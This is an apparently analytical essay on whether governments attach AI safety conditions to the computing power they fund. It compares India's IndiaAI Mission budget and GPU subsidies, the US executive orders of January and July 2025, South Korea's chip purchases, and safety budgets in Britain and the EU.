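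This makes it difficult to say whether the 2023 rules resolved a conflict. Someone decided what the rules would say, and that decision has held for more than three years. The 1,245 filed services provide a measure of growth. But no document shows which ministry wanted what, and outsiders cannot measure what the filing tests prevent because the CAC does not publish the results. The case looks like a lasting settlement between growth and censorship, but there is only indirect evidence of how the two sides reached it.

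Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school and the other scholar in the Legal Daily interview, wants a future AI law to set out which body decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Ministries could still argue in private, but the public would at least know which body made the decision.

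## Do governments attach safety conditions to the computing power they pay for?

A company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Governments without such power can still bargain, because AI companies want things that governments own or pay for, such as chips, land and cheap loans. Officials can often write a safety condition into the contract without a new law, so that a company gets computing power only if it accepts safety tests.

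Governments attach conditions to the computing power they fund, but most concern who may use it, who benefits from the results and where the technology comes from. Few cover what a model can do. The most detailed safety conditions so far, in a US order from January 2025, lasted six months, and no data centre operated under them.

### Where a condition could go

Public money reaches compute in at least six ways, and each involves a document that could contain a safety condition.

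| Form of support | Example | Where the condition could go |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that the government buys | South Korea's purchases since 2025 | The agreement that a developer signs to use them |
| Subsidised hours on private chips | The IndiaAI Mission | The application for hours, or each payment |
| Land and permits | Data centres on American federal land | The lease |
| Loans and guarantees | The American initiative of July 2025 | The loan terms, with early repayment as the penalty |
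| Equity | India's reported deal with the start-up Sarvam | The shareholder agreement |
| Tax relief | India's tax holiday for data centres | The law that defines who qualifies |

A government has the most control when it buys the chips, because it can cut off a user who breaks the rules, and the least when it gives tax relief. *Budget 2026 and AI*, published by India's World, reports that India's latest budget introduced a long-term tax holiday for cloud and data-centre services. Companies normally claim such relief in their tax returns, and tax officials don't examine the models that run in the data centres. Parliament could still make a certificate from a testing body a condition of the relief. Britain does something similar with films, which must qualify as British before their makers can claim tax relief.

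The conditions a government can usefully attach also depend on who gets the money. A loan for a data centre goes to its owner, who may rent the chips to dozens of developers. The government can easily require the owner to secure the building and network, but the owner can't submit a tenant's model for testing unless the rental contract allows it. Subsidised computing hours go straight to the developer, so they are better suited to conditions about models.

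### India's budget

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.72 billion rupees over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. The electronics and IT ministry gave parliament's upper house the breakdown in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

| Part of the mission | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
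| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The government planned to spend 223 times as much on compute as on safety, and five times as much on overheads. The AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 cost Rs 65 crore, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*, which is more than three times the five-year safety budget.

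The split does not seem to have changed. In March 2026 the parliamentary committee that oversees the ministry printed the same figures in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, 2026). But the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore during the year, and budgeted 1,000 crore for 2026–27, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. By 9 February 2026 the body that runs the mission had received only 401 crore, about 4% of the five-year total, as the website veda.ng calculates from another parliamentary answer. The ministry has not published spending by pillar, so outsiders can't tell whether safety has received more or less than its 0.2%.

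In January 2025 the government announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and companies, but it has not obviously brought new money either. According to the National e-Governance Division (2025), the institute's partners take up projects under the mission's safety pillar, so they presumably share the 20 crore.

If the first eight projects used up the whole safety budget, each would receive about 2.6 crore rupees, or some $300,000. They cover subjects such as bias in health care, privacy, and "unlearning" (making a trained model forget something). These are sensible subjects for a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals, farms and schools. But judging by their titles, none of the projects tests whether a model helps with hacking or weapons.

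### How an Indian developer gets subsidised chips

Most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) available through IndiaAI, the chips that train and run AI models, belong to private cloud companies. IndiaAI approves these companies, which rent out their GPUs by the hour at prices set by tender. The average price was 115 rupees an hour in March 2025, and the government pays up to 40% of the price for eligible users, according to a ministry answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025). Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that developers of foundation models would get all their training compute free.

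An applicant goes through these steps on the mission's website:

1. The applicant registers, and officials check that it is an eligible start-up, researcher, student or public body.
2. It submits a project proposal with its technical approach, expected impact and estimated costs.
3. The system automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU hours. A committee reviews larger ones and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the following month.
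4. The user must start within 30 days and pays the cloud company whatever the subsidy doesn't cover.

At the average price, 5,000 chip-hours cost 575,000 rupees (about $6,500) and would run eight chips for 26 days. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch but enough to adapt an existing one, which can include removing its safeguards. A government that wanted to check only the larger projects could leave the automatic route unchanged and add safety questions to the committee's review.

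IndiaAI's website describes safeguards against unauthorized use of the chips: restrictions on network addresses, extra login checks, limits on each user's access, and audits. The application process does not mention a safety test for models built with the chips. Developers also don't have to share their models or data openly, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026).

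India has attached other conditions to its support for foundation models, which protect its investment and its access to the models. It pays in stages as developers reach milestones, and it may take shares in their projects, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*. In Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*, a senior official said that developers could sell their models but that the government would "retain full autonomy" to use them for public good.

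Sarvam, a start-up building a large Indian model, would get 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, at a cost that press reports collected by veda.ng put at 246.71 crore rupees. The government would cover 98.68 crore, or 40%, rather than the full cost that Outlook Business reported. It would do so through a loan-like instrument that could become a 1–2% stake in the company. The subsidy for this one model is almost five times the mission's entire safety budget.

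The total keeps growing. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and approved 237 projects for subsidised compute. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists about 1,326 crore rupees in compute subsidies, 65 times the safety budget. Much of this must be promised for future computing hours, because it is more than three times the cash the mission had received by February.

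### Safety budgets in other countries

The American testing centre has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. Congress provides $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year government loan. Britain's AI Security Institute has just under $90 million, almost six times as much. The EU publishes no single safety budget, but in 2025 the European Commission offered about €9 million for outside experts to help it test general-purpose models.

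| | Safety | Promotion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.46 crore rupees over five years | 4,563 crore for compute over five years | 1 to 223 |
| United States | $15 million for the testing centre this year | $8.9 billion for shares in the chip maker Intel, in 2025 | 1 to about 600 |
| United Kingdom | Just under $90 million a year for the institute | £225 million (about $300 million) for the Isambard-AI supercomputer | 1 to about 3 |
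| European Union | About €9 million for outside testing help | €20 billion planned for gigafactories | 1 to about 2,200 |

Each of these ratios compares different things, so they are not a ranking. The American ratio compares a yearly budget with a single investment that the government can resell, and Intel makes many chips that have nothing to do with AI. It also leaves out classified testing by the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. The European ratio compares a small contract with a target that the Commission hopes to reach partly with private money, and it leaves out the salaries of the AI Office's staff. In Britain, some of the promotion money also supports safety work, because the institute has priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers.

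All four ratios also exaggerate how much governments neglect safety, because chips are expensive and testing a model takes far fewer of them than training it. A government could spend a hundred times more on compute than on safety and still test every model it paid to train.

Safety funding per government-supported model is a more useful measure. India has 20.46 crore rupees for safety and 20 foundation-model proposals, so even if it dropped its work on bias and privacy, it could spend only about 1 crore (a little over $100,000) on testing each model. That might pay one or two engineers for a while, but it would not cover the kind of tests that Britain's institute runs.

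South Korea shows how much power a government can gain by owning the chips. In 2025 its science ministry spent 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) on roughly 13,000 advanced chips, or about 110 million won each including servers and other costs. Under the country's AI Basic Act, a company that ignores a safety order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about a quarter of the cost of one chip. With a clause in the agreement for using the chips, the ministry could make a much more serious threat, since a developer that lost the use of 500 chips would lose access to equipment worth some 55 billion won.

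### Two American orders

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites on their land where companies could build data centres capable of training frontier models. Companies would bid for the sites, and the departments would choose the winners partly on their plans for safety and security. The winners would sign leases with a long list of terms.

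One term required the companies to follow technical standards for protecting their buildings, networks and model weights. The Commerce Department, acting through its AI Safety Institute (the testing centre's original name), would choose the standards with advice from defence, energy and intelligence officials.

Another term required companies to sign an agreement with the institute on research and evaluations. It covered every model that anyone developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, including models trained elsewhere. The institute was to look for "national-security or other significant risks", which is much wider than the hacking tests in the June 2026 order on model releases. Companies would also help the government regularly assess their models' implications for national security.

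President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 in a single sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025).

| | Order of January 2025 | Order of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Build frontier data centres in the United States under set principles | Build quickly by "easing Federal regulatory burdens" |
| Projects covered | Frontier data centres on Defense and Energy land | Among others, projects that need over 100 megawatts or have at least $500 million committed |
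| Who pays | Companies pay all costs, including a market rent | Government support could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy |
| Security | Standards for buildings, networks and model weights | No standards; leases on military land depend on security considerations |
| Model tests | An agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Investors | Companies report them and limit any that officials object to | No such term |
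| Spare compute | A plan to offer it to small firms | No such term |
| Electricity | New clean power to match the centre's use hour by hour | Support can include gas, coal and nuclear equipment |

The government dropped the safety conditions just as its support became more generous. Under the January order, a company paid full price for the land and accepted the tests, while under the July order it could receive public money without accepting any tests. Trump's July order does not explain why the safety terms had to go. It argues generally that federal rules slow construction, which is a reasonable complaint about environmental permits but does not obviously apply to testing a model after the building is finished.

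Biden's order was weaker than the list makes it look. The agreement with the institute was for "collaborative" work, with no pass mark and no power to stop a model. Departments had to require the terms only as far as they judged this consistent with national defence, national security or the public interest, so an unwilling secretary could drop them. A company that could find a private site with enough electricity also had little reason to pay the government a market rent and accept ten extra terms.

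Nobody found out whether companies would have accepted it, because the Department of Energy was still choosing sites in July and named four of them, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, the day after Trump revoked the order. The episode is good evidence that a president can cancel such conditions overnight, but we can't tell from it whether they slow construction or improve safety.

The July order doesn't stop officials from asking for security standards when they negotiate a lease or a loan, but a clause on environmental review may discourage them. Federal funding normally counts as a government action that requires such a review. The order exempts funding if the agency lacks "substantial project-specific control" over how the recipient uses it, and presumes the agency lacks that control when the government pays less than half the cost. An agency that wrote detailed terms into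 a loan could weaken that presumption and expose the project to review. A requirement to test models may be too far removed from construction to count as control, but a cautious lawyer might leave it out anyway.

The same administration has demanded more from foreign buyers of American chips, including security commitments in its deals with the Gulf states. It fears that they will pass the chips on, a risk it does not see with data centres in the United States, although spies can steal a model's weights from those too.

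### Conditions now in force

Britain reserves compute for safety research by giving its AI Security Institute priority access to its public supercomputers. Because this condition applies to the machines and puts no burden on developers, they have no reason to oppose it. The United States has a weaker version, a pilot programme started by the National Science Foundation in 2024 that gives researchers free compute, much of it donated by companies. Its first call for proposals favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI. Neither arrangement requires anyone to submit a model for testing.

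The European Union has less need to put safety conditions in contracts because its AI Act already applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, whoever paid for the chips. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A gigafactory contract could fill this gap by requiring tests during training, when a model may already be dangerous if stolen.

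The EU's existing conditions have mostly been about openness. In 2024 four European companies won a total of 8 million hours on public supercomputers in a competition for large AI models. In return they were to release the models for non-commercial use or publish their research. An openness condition can work against safety, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, though the risk was slight for models as small as these.

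No government appears to have withdrawn computing power from a developer because its model was unsafe. The one enforced condition that stands out concerned national origin. In 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build a Korean foundation model and lent them government chips. Each team had to build its model independently, and teams were to be eliminated in regular rounds. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver, partly because its model used a component from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. It did so even though Ha Jung-woo, the president's former senior secretary for AI, had come from Naver's research laboratory.

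### Do conditions drive companies away?

Promotion ministries object that conditions slow construction, and evidence from India partly supports them. According to an Economic Times report cited by veda.ng, cloud companies had committed 33,099 chips to the IndiaAI mission, which had assigned 12,638 of them to users, but only 7,418 were in use. The Takshashila Institution argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, since officials have to ration cheap compute by vetting applicants. Requiring safety paperwork as well could leave even more chips idle.

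But the Indian scheme has no safety test, so such a test cannot explain the idle chips. The more likely causes are the eligibility checks, fixed quotas and narrow choice of chips that the think tank also describes. How much delay a new condition adds depends on where in the process officials put it. The Indian committee already spends at least two weeks each month on large requests, and it could read a two-page safety plan in the same round without delaying its decision.

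If India reserved 1% of its compute budget for safety research, researchers would get computing hours worth about ₹46 crore, more than twice the current safety budget. Start-ups would not have to wait longer, because most of the committed chips are idle.

A harder objection is that recipients will go elsewhere. The richest American laboratories raise their own money and can build on private land. A condition on public support binds the companies that need it, and these tend to be small firms whose models are well behind the frontier. The Takshashila Institution notes that American and Chinese laboratories are still at the cutting edge, while India concentrates on everyday uses. So the Indian government has the most influence over the developers whose models are least likely to be dangerous.

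This is the best argument against relying on funding conditions, and it is mostly right about money. It is weaker when the government controls something a rich company can't easily buy, such as a large site with a power connection. Large companies have also accepted strict conditions when the support was big enough. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, recipients may not significantly expand advanced production in China for ten years, and the government can take back its money if they do. Samsung, Intel and TSMC all accepted these terms, TSMC in return for a grant of up to $6.6 billion, about a tenth of what it planned to invest in Arizona at the time.

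The government has been the less reliable party. In a deal in August 2025, the Trump administration turned most of Intel's unpaid grants into shares and gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. Conditions that exist only in a contract last as long as the officials who want them are in office, and the two infrastructure orders have the same weakness. A parliament can make such conditions more durable by putting them in the law that provides the money.

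### Keeping something back

A government willing to set safety conditions can still lose its influence by paying too early. Suppose Sarvam's subsidy of 98.68 crore is spread evenly over its six months, about 16 crore a month, and the contract requires a safety test that would cost the company 20 crore in repairs and delay. After the first month the government can still withhold about 82 crore, so the company will comply. By the end of the sixth month, when the model is finished and testers can examine it properly, the government has nothing left to withhold.

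A government can avoid this by holding back a final payment larger than the likely cost of complying, or by requiring the developer to repay the subsidy if it refuses the test. It can also make the next allocation of chips depend on the last model's results, which works well with companies that expect to train a new model every year. India's milestone payments would suit the first method, because the ministry could make a safety test the last milestone.

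Someone then has to declare that a developer has failed. In India and South Korea, the ministry that picks the developers also oversees the safety institute, so it would have to declare its own national champion unsafe. A ministry that holds shares in the developer would have another reason not to do so. The multitask model predicts that such a ministry will be lenient, yet the Korean ministry did drop Naver.

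The difference was probably outside scrutiny. The independence rule was public, people outside the company had published a comparison showing that Naver's component resembled Alibaba's, and the other teams stood to gain if the ministry applied the rule. A ministry that could also eliminate teams on safety grounds would give rival developers the same reason to look for dangerous flaws in each other's models.
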